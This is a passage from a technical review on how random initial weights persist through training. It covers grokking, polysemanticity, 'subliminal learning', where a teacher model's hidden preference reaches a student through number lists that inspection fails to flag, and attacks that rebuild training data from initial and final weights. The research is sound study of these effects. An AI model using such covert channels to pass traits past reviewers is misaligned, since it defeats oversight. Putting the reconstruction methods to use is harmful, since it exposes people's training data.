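Their main experiment used a regression task whose target was half the square of the input's component along one direction in a D-dimensional space. They varied the output scale α, which controls how lazy the network is, and a number ε, which controls how strongly the initial kernel favors quadratic functions. A lazy network needs about D²/(2ε) examples to learn this task, while a feature-learning network needs only a number proportional to D. For D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the lazy network needs about 10,000 examples and the feature-learning network some multiple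 of 100. With a number of examples between these amounts, a network can fit its training data early and generalize late.

A larger α lengthened the delay and raised the final test loss, while a small α removed the delay. A smaller ε also lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss, because a network with poor initial features had to learn better ones.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 90% of the pairs for addition modulo 23. It grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay, so its initial values never faded. Nanda and colleagues' transformer needed weight decay or another regularizer to grok. A network can therefore go from memorizing to generalizing while its whole initialization remains in the weights.

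Weight decay can determine when a network switches from its kernel solution to feature learning. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) cites a result for networks whose initial weights are larger than usual by a factor s. With a small weight decay λ, such a network leaves its kernel solution after a training time of order log(s)/λ. Weight decay takes the same time to shrink the initial weights by a factor of s. In this setting, feature learning therefore takes over at about the point where the initial weights have shrunk to the usual size.

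*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports the two-stage account with a formal analysis in which training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then slowly drifts to the feature-learning one. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models first, attributes grokking to a poor starting point that smaller initial weights would avoid.

### Why a fixed kernel fails at addition

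Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved that lazy networks need far more data on this task. The random initial weights have the same distribution for every input symbol, so swapping the symbols for 3 and 8 everywhere would not change how hard the task is for the kernel. A kernel method that learns the addition table must therefore do equally well on every relabeled version of it. But its predictions from m examples are combinations of only m fixed functions, which can't cover so many tables unless m is large.

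The theorem states that for some constant C, a kernel method trained on fewer than C·p² of the p² pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of always answering zero. The share of the table it needs therefore doesn't shrink as p grows. Mohamadi and colleagues also proved that feature-learning networks of a suitable kind need only about p^(5/3) pairs, apart from logarithmic factors. The share they need falls as 1/p^(1/3), so making p eight times larger halves it.

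In a very wide lazy network with a separate set of inputs for each number, the kernel fails because it depends only on whether two pairs have the same first number, the same second number, both or neither. If p = 7 and 5 + 4 is missing from the training data, the most similar training examples are the other sums that begin with 5 or end with 4, and none of them has the correct answer, 2. Each example mainly adds weight to its own answer, so the most similar ones all push the prediction toward wrong answers.

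This reasoning predicts that the network will do worse than random guessing on new pairs. In experiments by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan with p = 31, networks that had just memorized their training pairs got none of the new pairs right, although guessing would get about 3% right. That fits the prediction but doesn't prove that the networks were lazy.

Mohamadi and colleagues tested for laziness more directly by tracking the kernel during training. It barely changed until the network had fitted the training data, then changed by orders of magnitude more. Smaller initial weights shortened the delay and could eliminate it. Their proofs cover two-layer networks that square each neuron's input. Their lower bound for kernel methods concerns squared error, and they leave open whether such a method must misclassify most new pairs.

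### Disagreement about transformers

Kumar and colleagues reported that they also eliminated grokking in Nanda and colleagues' transformer by lowering α to 0.15. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, dispute what this kind of experiment shows. When researchers vary α, they usually multiply the step size by 1/α² to keep the speed of training constant. This works for plain gradient descent with squared error. But AdamW already divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so α mostly cancels out and the correction itself changes the speed. At α = 0.15, the correction would multiply both the step size and the weight decay per step by 44, and either increase can speed up generalization on its own.

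When Singh and colleagues kept the step size at 0.001, the trend reversed, and networks with a larger α generalized sooner. They also measured how many directions the final hidden layer used for the training pairs. This number changed continuously from the start, which they take as evidence that the transformer learns features throughout.

Mohamadi and colleagues had concluded that simple transformers leave the kernel regime only after memorizing. Both findings could be correct, since features may change from the start while the kernel changes far more later. But the evidence for a distinct lazy stage is stronger for two-layer networks under plain gradient descent than for transformers under AdamW. There is less doubt about where training ends, because Singh and colleagues found periodic solutions in all the transformer variants they compared for this purpose.

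Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that features can also improve before the network's behavior does. They trained 20 networks with 512 hidden neurons, using updates related to Muon. Over a stretch of 7,500 steps, accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to more than 90%, while the training loss varied by less than 8%. They also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden features, using only the training pairs. This layer passed 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did. An analyst who examined the hidden features during that period could have found a usable rule that the network's answers did not yet show.

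### What an analyst can read

The table compares the two solutions for p = 113, with 30% of the pairs used for training. The count for the lazy solution comes from the kernel formula, which has one coefficient for each combination of training pair and possible answer.

| | Lazy solution | Feature-learning solution |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the learned function | Weighted sum over training pairs | Sum of cosines |
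| Numbers in the formula | About 433,000 coefficients | 5 frequencies and 5 strengths |
| What the analyst needs besides the weights | The training pairs | Nothing |
| Success on new pairs | Poor | Nearly complete |

The ten numbers in the right-hand column account for 95% of the variation in the scores of Nanda and colleagues' network. Replacing the scores with an approximation based on these ten numbers even lowered the test loss.

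The lazy solution is easier to analyze mathematically. Theorists can calculate its whole training path and often its expected error. An analyst may not even need the random seed to reconstruct most of the learned function. The gradients hardly change in the lazy regime, so the trained weights give nearly the same kernel as the initial ones. The analyst can use this kernel and the training pairs to reconstruct most of the function, apart from the network's random initial output.

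But such a formula explains an answer only by listing training examples and their similarities. In modular addition, the similarity is simply how many numbers two pairs share, and an analyst can see why it fails. The similarity between two photographs would be a sum over millions of weights with no obvious meaning. The formula lets the analyst predict the output but doesn't give a shorter description of how the network arrives at it.

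Feature learning doesn't guarantee a readable solution either. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC says it fully understands one network with 10 weights and more or less understands one with 32. Another, with 432 weights and 16 neurons, finds the right position in a list of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC found that five of its neurons track quantities such as the largest number so far, but it couldn't work out the dense connections of most of the other eleven. ARC doesn't list leftover initialization among the obstacles.

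The description of the modular addition networks may change. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), McCracken and colleagues now interpret them as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several of its remainders.

### Accidents that outlast the random weights

Initialization can also determine which frequency each neuron learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies, which grow side by side, and ends up with one. The frequency that comes to dominate is usually one that starts out strong and whose waves in the neuron's input and output weights are already well aligned. Its lead then grows exponentially. He and colleagues proved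 this for a simplified network with small initial weights.

As a result, which neuron gets which frequency is arbitrary. This doesn't hide anything here, because a Fourier transform of the trained weights reveals each neuron's frequency without the seed. Arbitrary assignment is more of a problem when it gives one neuron two unrelated functions.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. The usual explanation is that a network has more features to represent than neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, describe another cause that operates even when there are neurons to spare. Their research report *Incidental polysemanticity* demonstrates it in a small network that must reproduce its input. There are n features and m neurons, with m at least as large as n, and each input contains exactly one feature. The process has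 four steps:

1. Each feature starts with a random weight to every neuron, and one of these weights happens to be the largest in absolute value.
2. Training makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while a penalty on neuron activity pulls all weights toward zero at the same constant rate. Suppose the growth is 2% per step and the penalty is 0.005. A weight of 0.5 gains 0.010 and loses 0.005, so it grows. A weight of 0.1 gains only 0.002 and loses 0.005, so it shrinks.
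3. The growth slows as the network learns to reproduce the feature, so more and more weights lose out to the penalty. In the end one neuron represents the feature, most likely the one with the largest initial weight.
4. Two features may have the same winning neuron. If their weights have the same sign, each feature also triggers the other's output, and the resulting error drives at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the unwanted output is negative. The network replaces negative outputs with zero, so there is no error and both features stay.

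There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has the same winner with probability 1/m, and the signs are opposite half the time. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about

n²/(4m).

With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 shared neurons when m = 256 and 4 when m = 4,096, even though the larger network has 16 neurons for every feature. The group trained networks across this range and found that the counts followed the formula fairly accurately, including the factor of 1/4. Getting the expected number down to one would take 16,384 neurons.

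Almost nothing of W0 is left in these networks at the end of training. The losing weights are near zero, and the winning ones are close to 1 or −1 whatever their initial size. The only remaining effects of W0 are which neuron wins and the sign of its weight. Removing what is left of W0 could not undo these effects, because training has built them into the learned weights.

An analyst can still work out that such a neuron signals, for example, dogs when its activity is positive and airplanes when it is negative. But they might waste time looking for a connection between dogs and airplanes. They could find out that the pairing was a coincidence from the seed, or by retraining from a different seed, which would usually pair other features. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether they could find this out from the trained weights alone. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026)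 notes that a neuron's mixed responses do not reveal their cause, and that Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

Accidental sharing is easy in the small network because two features never occur in the same input. One reader of the report predicted that sharing would be much rarer if they did. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but consider it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together. The penalty they used is also uncommon in practice. They suggest splitting a shared neuron into two copies, adding a little noise to each and training further, in the hope that each copy will come to represent one feature.

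### From toy tasks to language models

Modular addition is unusually easy to analyze. It has one exact rule, few enough inputs to test them all, and a known way to express the rule briefly in terms of waves. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work, that their measures apply only to this task, and that larger models use more circuits for harder problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, observes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Researchers can't yet use these measures to find a mechanism that nobody has identified.

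Memorization also plays a different role in language models. In modular addition, memorized answers become unnecessary once the network has learned the rule, and weight decay can remove them. A language model has to store many facts that don't follow from any rule, such as people's birthdays, and a lookup table is the right solution for those. Its weights may therefore permanently contain both lookup tables and rules.

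The evidence on where language models lie between the regimes is indirect. Pretraining, the long initial training on general text, seems to take them well outside the lazy regime: Kosson and colleagues found that larger weight changes were necessary, Lauditi and colleagues observed a reshaped bulk, and W0 decays in long runs. Simon and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that fine-tuning is closer to the lazy regime. A finished model may thus combine a long period of feature learning with a final, nearly linear update that starts from the pretrained weights instead of a random draw.

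## Experiments in which two parties share the starting point

If an initialization worked like a cryptographic key, some information would look meaningless to people without the initialization but be usable by anyone who had it. Two kinds of experiment come close to testing this. Some researchers train one model on another's apparently meaningless outputs and check whether the result depends on the two models sharing a starting point. Others use a network's initial and final weights to reconstruct its training data.

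### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called "subliminal learning" (published in *Nature* in 2026). They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that could refer to owls and trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student then named owls as its favorite animal more often than before. According to Hadley and Gultepe's *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), other tests of the lists, including inspection by language models, failed to identify the preference.

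The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher instructed to prefer cats. The original model named cats in 3.1% of its answers. A student trained on the teacher's numbers named them in 91.1% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference named them in 2.9%.

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. The shared starting point in these experiments is a finished language model, although people often describe the result as a need for a "shared initialization". That model contains everything it learned in pretraining, plus whatever remains of W0. To test the effect of the random draw alone, researchers need either networks that start untrained or pairs of language models that share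 W0 but not their later training.

### Why the same starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which the teacher and student start from the same weights θ0. The teacher takes one small gradient step that lowers its loss L. The student then takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, and the inputs used for this can be anything. To first order, the student's step can't raise L and normally lowers it.

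The proof is short if the student minimizes half the squared difference between the outputs. Let Δ = −ε∇L(θ0) be the teacher's step, and let J be the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight at θ0. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. The student's gradient step is therefore ηJᵀJΔ, and it changes L by about

∇L(θ0) · ηJᵀJΔ = −(η/ε)·‖JΔ‖².

A squared length is never negative, so L falls unless the teacher's step left the imitated outputs unchanged. The product is a square because both networks start from the same weights and therefore share the same table J. With different starting weights, the product would involve two unrelated tables and could have either sign.

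A network with three weights shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the network receives the input 1 and has two outputs, a·b for its task and a·c as an extra output with no purpose. It starts with a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 2, and only a can change. Training on the task raises a to 0.6, which also raises the extra output from 1.0 to 1.2. If a student with the same starting weights learns to give 1.2 as its extra output, it must also move a to 0.6, so its task output matches the teacher's at 0.6. A student that starts with c = −2 instead can give 1.2 only by moving a to −0.6, which makes its task output −0.6.

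In the lazy regime, J stays fixed, so the argument applies to all of training. The student recovers the part of the teacher's update that affects the outputs it imitates. Outside that regime, J changes as the weights move, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the student's later steps help with the teacher's task.

### Recognizing digits after training on noise

Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with networks that start from random weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this experiment with 100 seeds. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the first ten outputs. The student started from the same W0 and learned to imitate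 the teacher's other three outputs on images of pure noise.

The students classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The steps that improved imitation were only very slightly aligned with those that would have improved classification (average cosine similarity 0.0075), but the alignment was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the students still imitated the three outputs about as well.

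Li, Ying and colleagues directly tested the role of the initial weights, W0, in a network with one hidden layer. A student with the teacher's initialization reached 75.2% accuracy, while one with a different initialization reached 9.5%. Training only the hidden layer gave 73.1%, so nearly all the useful change was in that layer.

Training the student to imitate the extra outputs produces no gradient for the weights that lead to its digit outputs, so those weights keep their random starting values. They still work because the teacher's hidden layer adapted to output weights that began with the same values, and the student copied much of that adaptation. A student initialized with different random values has output weights that don't fit the adaptation it copied.

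In these small networks, W0 acts like a key. The teacher's responses to noise help a student learn to recognize digits only if the student starts from W0. But this doesn't explain how the teacher recognizes digits, because the student's weights are no easier to interpret than the teacher's.

### Separating the random start from later training

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did the corresponding experiment with language models. They used versions of Pythia-160M and of billion-weight OLMo models that differ in initialization, the order of training data, or the text they trained on (the corpus).

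Tang and colleagues gave each teacher a preference by training it on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the chosen animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and a student trained on 10,000 of the results. Control students instead trained on numbers from a model without the added preference. The researchers measured the probability each student gave to the animal as the next word in 50 new sentences.

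Transfer varied greatly with the training settings, so an average over all runs could have hidden a real effect. Tang and colleagues therefore counted "exceedances", runs in which the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. They used 20,000 random permutations to estimate how many would occur by chance. For Pythia models with different initializations and the same data order, they found 957 exceedances, while 95% of the permutations produced no more than 264. Every condition in the table had a p-value of 0.00005, the smallest this test can give.

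| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
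| Same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Between sizes or families** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that transfer doesn't require a shared initialization. The evidence is strong, since transfer occurs even between models of different sizes, which can't share an initialization. But the effect is usually small without a shared initialization. The medians also include only the runs that beat every control, so in the third row they leave out 84% of runs.

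In Pythia, sharing W0 is clearly associated with more transfer, but sharing the complete trained model matters far more. Models with the same W0 that were trained on the same text in a different order had about a sixth of the same-model median gain, in half as many runs. Comparisons between rows need some caution because some models are better teachers or students than others. The row with different initializations and the same data order depends on only two specially trained models.

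Tang and colleagues had to train those two because the published ones were mislabeled. The public Pythia models were described as having different initial weights. Their first saved copies did differ, but after one step all of them had the weights of the original Pythia-160M. The final models also show the mix-up. A model's table of tokens contains some unused rows that never receive a gradient from the data, so weight decay shrinks them but leaves them pointing in the direction set at initialization. After 143,000 steps, those rows still pointed in the same direction as the original's, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997.

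The group also retrained Pythia-160M itself with the original seed, data order and version of the training software, but on different hardware, which changes how rounding errors accumulate. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models that share W0 but saw their data in a different order. Someone who has the seed and the training program, which in principle determine the finished weights, may therefore still end up with a different model.

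### Why Pythia and OLMo might differ

OLMo models that shared only their initialization did no better than those that shared neither initialization nor corpus. One possible reason is that these models were trained on different text, while the Pythia models with the same initialization were trained on the same text in a different order. Different text may move two models further apart and leave less of their initial similarity.

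The students' training also differed. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability, whereas the OLMo students' ability hardly changed. The two families may also have kept different shares of W0 after weight decay. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Tang and colleagues also had the student write ordinary text and trained it on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences transferred in all four Pythia conditions, with no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model. The teacher's probabilities cover animal names even when the text mentions no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names sharply reduced transfer. Any model with a compatible vocabulary could therefore learn from much of the signal, which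 may be why a shared starting point helped so little.

### What the numbers carry

Subliminal learning has several competing explanations, though they partly address different questions. The simplest is that the teacher's preference for an animal changes how often each number appears in its lists. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. Between copies of the same model, the new lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo, so the order or context of the numbers evidently matters more in OLMo. Anyone can count the numbers without a key, but connecting the counts with a particular animal still requires a suitable model.

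Simon Schrodi and colleagues trace the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Masking these positions removes most of the transfer, according to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026). The finding shows where the signal is in the data, but not how it becomes a preference.

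Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) address that step in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behavior in a particular way when added to the model's internal activity. They found that the teacher's instruction acts largely like such a vector, and that training on the numbers the teacher generates gives the student a similar vector. When they undid the student's change along that vector's direction, the student lost more than half of its acquired preference. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

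Hadley and Gultepe found such a match only when they created the teacher's preference with a steering vector, not when they used a written instruction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, another 2026 paper, links the effect to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through small added matrices. But Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer in Pythia-160M by changing all the weights with plain gradient descent.

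Hadley and Gultepe offer the explanation closest to the idea of a random key. They propose that, for this purpose, the teacher is in effect a random network. In their account, an instruction about owls shifts the numbers it generates through accidental, meaningless connections, and a student with the same connections can trace the shift back to owls. To test this, they added random noise to the weights of two models and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

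That experiment shows that random structure shared by two models can strengthen transfer. It doesn't show that leftover W0 does the same in ordinary models, because the researchers added the noise after training. Tang and colleagues' results from earlier stages of pretraining are also evidence against a purely random mechanism. Transfer between identical copies of Pythia-160M was weak at early checkpoints and rose sharply later, although teachers trained from the early checkpoints already had strong preferences.

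A random network should also treat similar preferences as unrelated. Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested this in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* with groups of 30 colors, cities, animals and other traits. A teacher instructed to prefer emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than the probability of "emerald". In all 30 settings they examined, traits transferred more strongly to other traits in the same group than to traits in different groups. The connection between a preference and the numbers that transmit it therefore preserves some meaning, which the model must have learned.

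### Reading the preference without training a student

An analyst who has the base model can sometimes find the hidden preference directly. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for a written instruction that made the base model most likely to produce the teacher's numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the instruction they found named the right animal. The method also worked on some number lists that had failed to give a student the preference.

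Amjith and colleagues identified the preference without the lists. They calculated which words a student's weight update from fine-tuning made more likely, and this revealed the trait of nearly every student. Separating the update from the starting weights therefore made the update readable in this case. But the starting weights belonged to a trained model, and the analysis relied on that model's learned representation of words, which subtracting a random W0 would not provide.

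### Recovering training data from two sets of weights

Knowing the random W0 can reveal a great deal about a lazy network, whose update is a weighted sum of gradients at W0, one for each training example. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, turned this into an attack. The attacker subtracts the initial weights from the final ones and searches for inputs x̂ᵢ and coefficients αᵢ that minimize

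‖(θ − θ0) − Σᵢ αᵢ ∇f(x̂ᵢ; θ0)‖².

Loo and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite width, an attack using a network's initial and final weights recovers the entire training set. In networks of finite width, the attack's success depended heavily on how far training departed from the lazy limit. Unusual examples were the easiest to recover.

The width required can be estimated roughly by counting equations and unknowns. Each weight supplies one equation, and each pixel value in each training image is an unknown. According to *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025), reconstruction succeeds once the number of weights in the last layer exceeds about the number of images times the number of values in each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 100 images require about 307,000 last-layer weights, or a width of about 31,000 in a network with ten outputs. Above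 the threshold, the recovered images looked the same as the originals. The attacker needed the final weights of every layer and the initial weights of only the last layer.

Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, proved that training data can be approximately recovered at a large enough finite width if the first layer stays frozen at its random values. They also found a shortcut for networks that train every layer without weight decay, since every row of the first layer's update is then a combination of training inputs.

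In one test, the 100 training inputs had 60 values each but varied in only 30 directions. The researchers subtracted the initial weights and used the singular values of the first layer's update to find those directions. Restricting the search to them roughly halved the network width needed for the attack. The method also reconstructed CIFAR-10 images reasonably well from a five-layer network, though the training sets contained only 10 or 100 images.

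Subtracting the wrong initialization would leave the update plus the difference between two random draws. In a lazy layer of width 4,096, that difference would be more than 5,000 times as large as the update in Frobenius norm. The seed is clearly useful here because it lets the attacker remove the random initialization exactly.

### Recovering data without the initial weights

Some attacks don't need W0. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) uses a property of certain classifiers whose loss keeps falling as their weights grow. After long training, the final weight vector points in nearly the same direction as a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples, this time taken at the final weights. The starting weights become negligible compared with the growth, so the attack can ignore them. It recovered about 50 of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. The attack can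 also use prior knowledge, such as the range of possible pixel values, and *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) argues that its success depends on such knowledge.

For other networks outside the lazy regime, the simple formula at W0 does not describe the update. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) discusses work by Tian and colleagues, who simulate the training process instead.

An attacker may not need the weights if the learned function is a kernel method. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) shows how to recover training examples by submitting inputs and observing outputs. A very wide lazy network learns approximately such a function, and its kernel hardly depends on the seed. Knowing the seed may therefore make it easier to extract the data from such a network, but may not be necessary.

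None of this comes close to recovering the training data of a large language model. Suzuki and colleagues trained a billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens, which leaves about a hundred unknown tokens for every weight, whether or not the seed is known.

### How far the comparison with a key goes

The comparison fits wide lazy networks best. From the initial and final weights together, one can recover the training examples and coefficients in the kernel formula for what such a network learned. That formula may still have a term for every training example.

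A shared starting point helps by degrees, unlike a cryptographic key, which normally works completely or not at all. In Pythia, transfer was strongest between copies of the same model, weaker between models that shared only W0 and their corpus, and still detectable between models that shared neither W0 nor data order. In language models, sharing the pretrained weights also helps much more than sharing the random initialization, and anyone can download the pretrained weights of an open model.

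Cryptographic keys are kept secret and chosen to be hard to guess, but the seed of the original Pythia-160M is 1234. Anyone who guesses it can run the public training code to regenerate the initial weights, W0, and check them against the unused rows in the finished model's token table.

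## Theory of random networks: random behavior and hidden patterns

An analyst without the seed has only the numbers in the weight matrices. Theorists have taken two approaches to studying what such numbers can hide. Some study whether the outputs of random networks look like independent random draws. Others study patterns that are certainly present in random data but that no known fast method can find.

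### How similarity changes from layer to layer

A random function's value on each input is a separate random draw, so knowing some values doesn't help predict others. No network can behave like this on all its inputs. A network with ten layers of width 100 has only 100,000 weights, but about 10³⁰ possible inputs made of 100 plus and minus signs. Its outputs could still look independent on a modest set of inputs.

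Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when they do. In their networks, the weights are Gaussian, all inputs have the same length, and the spread of the weights keeps signals at a constant size from layer to layer. The similarity of two inputs is a correlation k, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. When layers are very wide, the correlation after the next layer depends only on k:

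C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²].

Here σ is the activation function, meaning the nonlinear rule that each neuron applies to its sum. E stands for the average, z is a standard bell-curve variable, and z₁ and z₂ are two such variables with correlation k. For ReLU, the rule that replaces negative sums with zero, the formula becomes

C(k) = [√(1 − k²) + k·(π − arccos k)] / π.

Two inputs at right angles start at k = 0, and one layer raises their correlation to 1/π, or 0.32. This happens because ReLU never gives a negative value. Any two lists of its outputs both have positive averages, so they overlap even if the inputs were unrelated. A second layer raises the correlation to 0.49.

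These values agree with an experiment by Li and colleagues, who measured average similarities of 0.31 and 0.49 after one and two random ReLU layers. They also proved that the expected similarity starts at 1/π, rises with every layer and approaches 1.

Subtracting ReLU's average value, 1/√(2π) or about 0.40, from every output reverses the trend. The map for this shifted ReLU is (C(k) − 1/π)/(1 − 1/π), where C is the map for ordinary ReLU. The table shows what happens to two unrelated inputs as they pass through ReLU layers, and to two fairly similar inputs as they pass through shifted ReLU layers.

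| Layers passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, starting from 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Shifted ReLU, starting from 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

After ten layers, the unrelated inputs have become nearly parallel and the similar ones nearly unrelated.

Dunbar and Aaronson proved, for activation functions in general, that correlations between different inputs decay to zero exactly when the function is nonlinear and its average over a bell curve is zero. They then decay exponentially with the number of layers. The S-shaped function tanh meets the condition. ReLU doesn't, and neither does GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that many language models use.

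The main step of the proof is short. The map can be written as a power series,

C(k) = c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + …,

in which no coefficient is negative and all of them add up to 1. The first coefficient, c₀, is the squared average of σ divided by the average of σ². If the average of σ isn't zero, then c₀ is positive, so even unrelated inputs become correlated and the correlation can never settle at zero. If the average is zero, c₀ vanishes and C(k) equals k times (c₁ + c₂k + …). For k between 0 and 1, the factor in brackets is less than 1 unless σ is linear, so every layer brings the correlation closer to zero. For shifted ReLU, c₁ is 0.73, which means that a small correlation loses about a quarter of its size in each layer.

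Li and colleagues say that similarity grows in ReLU networks because ReLU is asymmetric. The theorem gives a more exact condition than asymmetry, since shifted ReLU is just as asymmetric but has the opposite effect.

### Limits of the theorem

Some pairs of inputs remain related at any depth. If σ is tanh and the neurons have no biases, reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of every output. The theorem therefore excludes inputs that are multiples of each other. Nearly identical inputs need many layers to separate. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.99 would still have a correlation of about 0.78 after ten layers of shifted ReLU.

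Real layers also have a finite width n, which adds corrections of order 1/n that can grow with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson estimate that for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with depth to keep these corrections small, assuming that the terms of order 1/n² behave well. If each extra layer required doubling the width, going from 10 layers to 40 would require a network a billion times as wide. A network of width n can therefore have only about log n layers, and the remaining dependence between its outputs shrinks only as a power of n. Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge that random reversible circuits do better, because the dependence is exponentially small in circuits of polynomial size.

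The theorem's most important limit is that it does not cover an inspector who has the weights. Its randomness comes from considering all possible draws of the weights for inputs fixed in advance. Once the software has drawn the weights, the network is an ordinary program, and anyone who has them can calculate every output. The weights act like the key of a pseudorandom function, which looks random only to people without the key.

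A network that behaves like a random function would also not be a good starting point for lazy learning. If its final hidden layer represents every input as unrelated to every other, adjusting the output weights to fit one example has almost no effect on the network's outputs for other inputs, so the network could memorize its training examples but not generalize to new ones.

### Untrained transformers

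Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers combine information from different tokens, and feedforward layers process each token separately. To see which kind makes different inputs look alike, Li and colleagues built 12-layer transformers with random weights, using one or both kinds of layer, and fed them sequences of random vectors. The final representations of different sequences had an average similarity of about 0.0001 with attention alone, 0.25 with feedforward layers alone, and 0.46 with both.

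Attention amplifies whatever similarity the feedforward layers create. At initialization it gives all earlier tokens nearly equal weight, so it roughly computes an average. Suppose a ReLU layer has produced vectors with a similarity of 1/π. Averaging T of them preserves the part they share and cancels much of the rest. The similarity between the averages of two sequences is then

T / (T + π − 1),

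which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. The experiment gave the same value.

GELU is almost linear for inputs close to zero, so it has little effect there. But transformers rescale their signals before each feedforward layer. In Li and colleagues' test, this raised the typical size of GELU's inputs from about 0.01 to 0.55, where the function curves enough to make outputs more alike.

An ordinary untrained language model is therefore far from a random function. The tokens it favors depend on the seed, and a faint trace of the seed survives training, so the outputs reveal something about W0.

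### A pattern on 50 coordinates

Even if a network behaves simply, its weights might contain a pattern that nobody can find. The theory of "planted problems" deals with this possibility, using problems in which someone places a pattern in random data and an analyst who knows what kind of pattern it is must find it.

A standard example is sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) describes a version in which each sample is a list of d random numbers. The samples vary most along one hidden direction, where their variance is 1 + β, compared with 1 in every perpendicular direction. The hidden direction is "sparse" because it involves only k of the d coordinates, each with a weight of ±1/√k.

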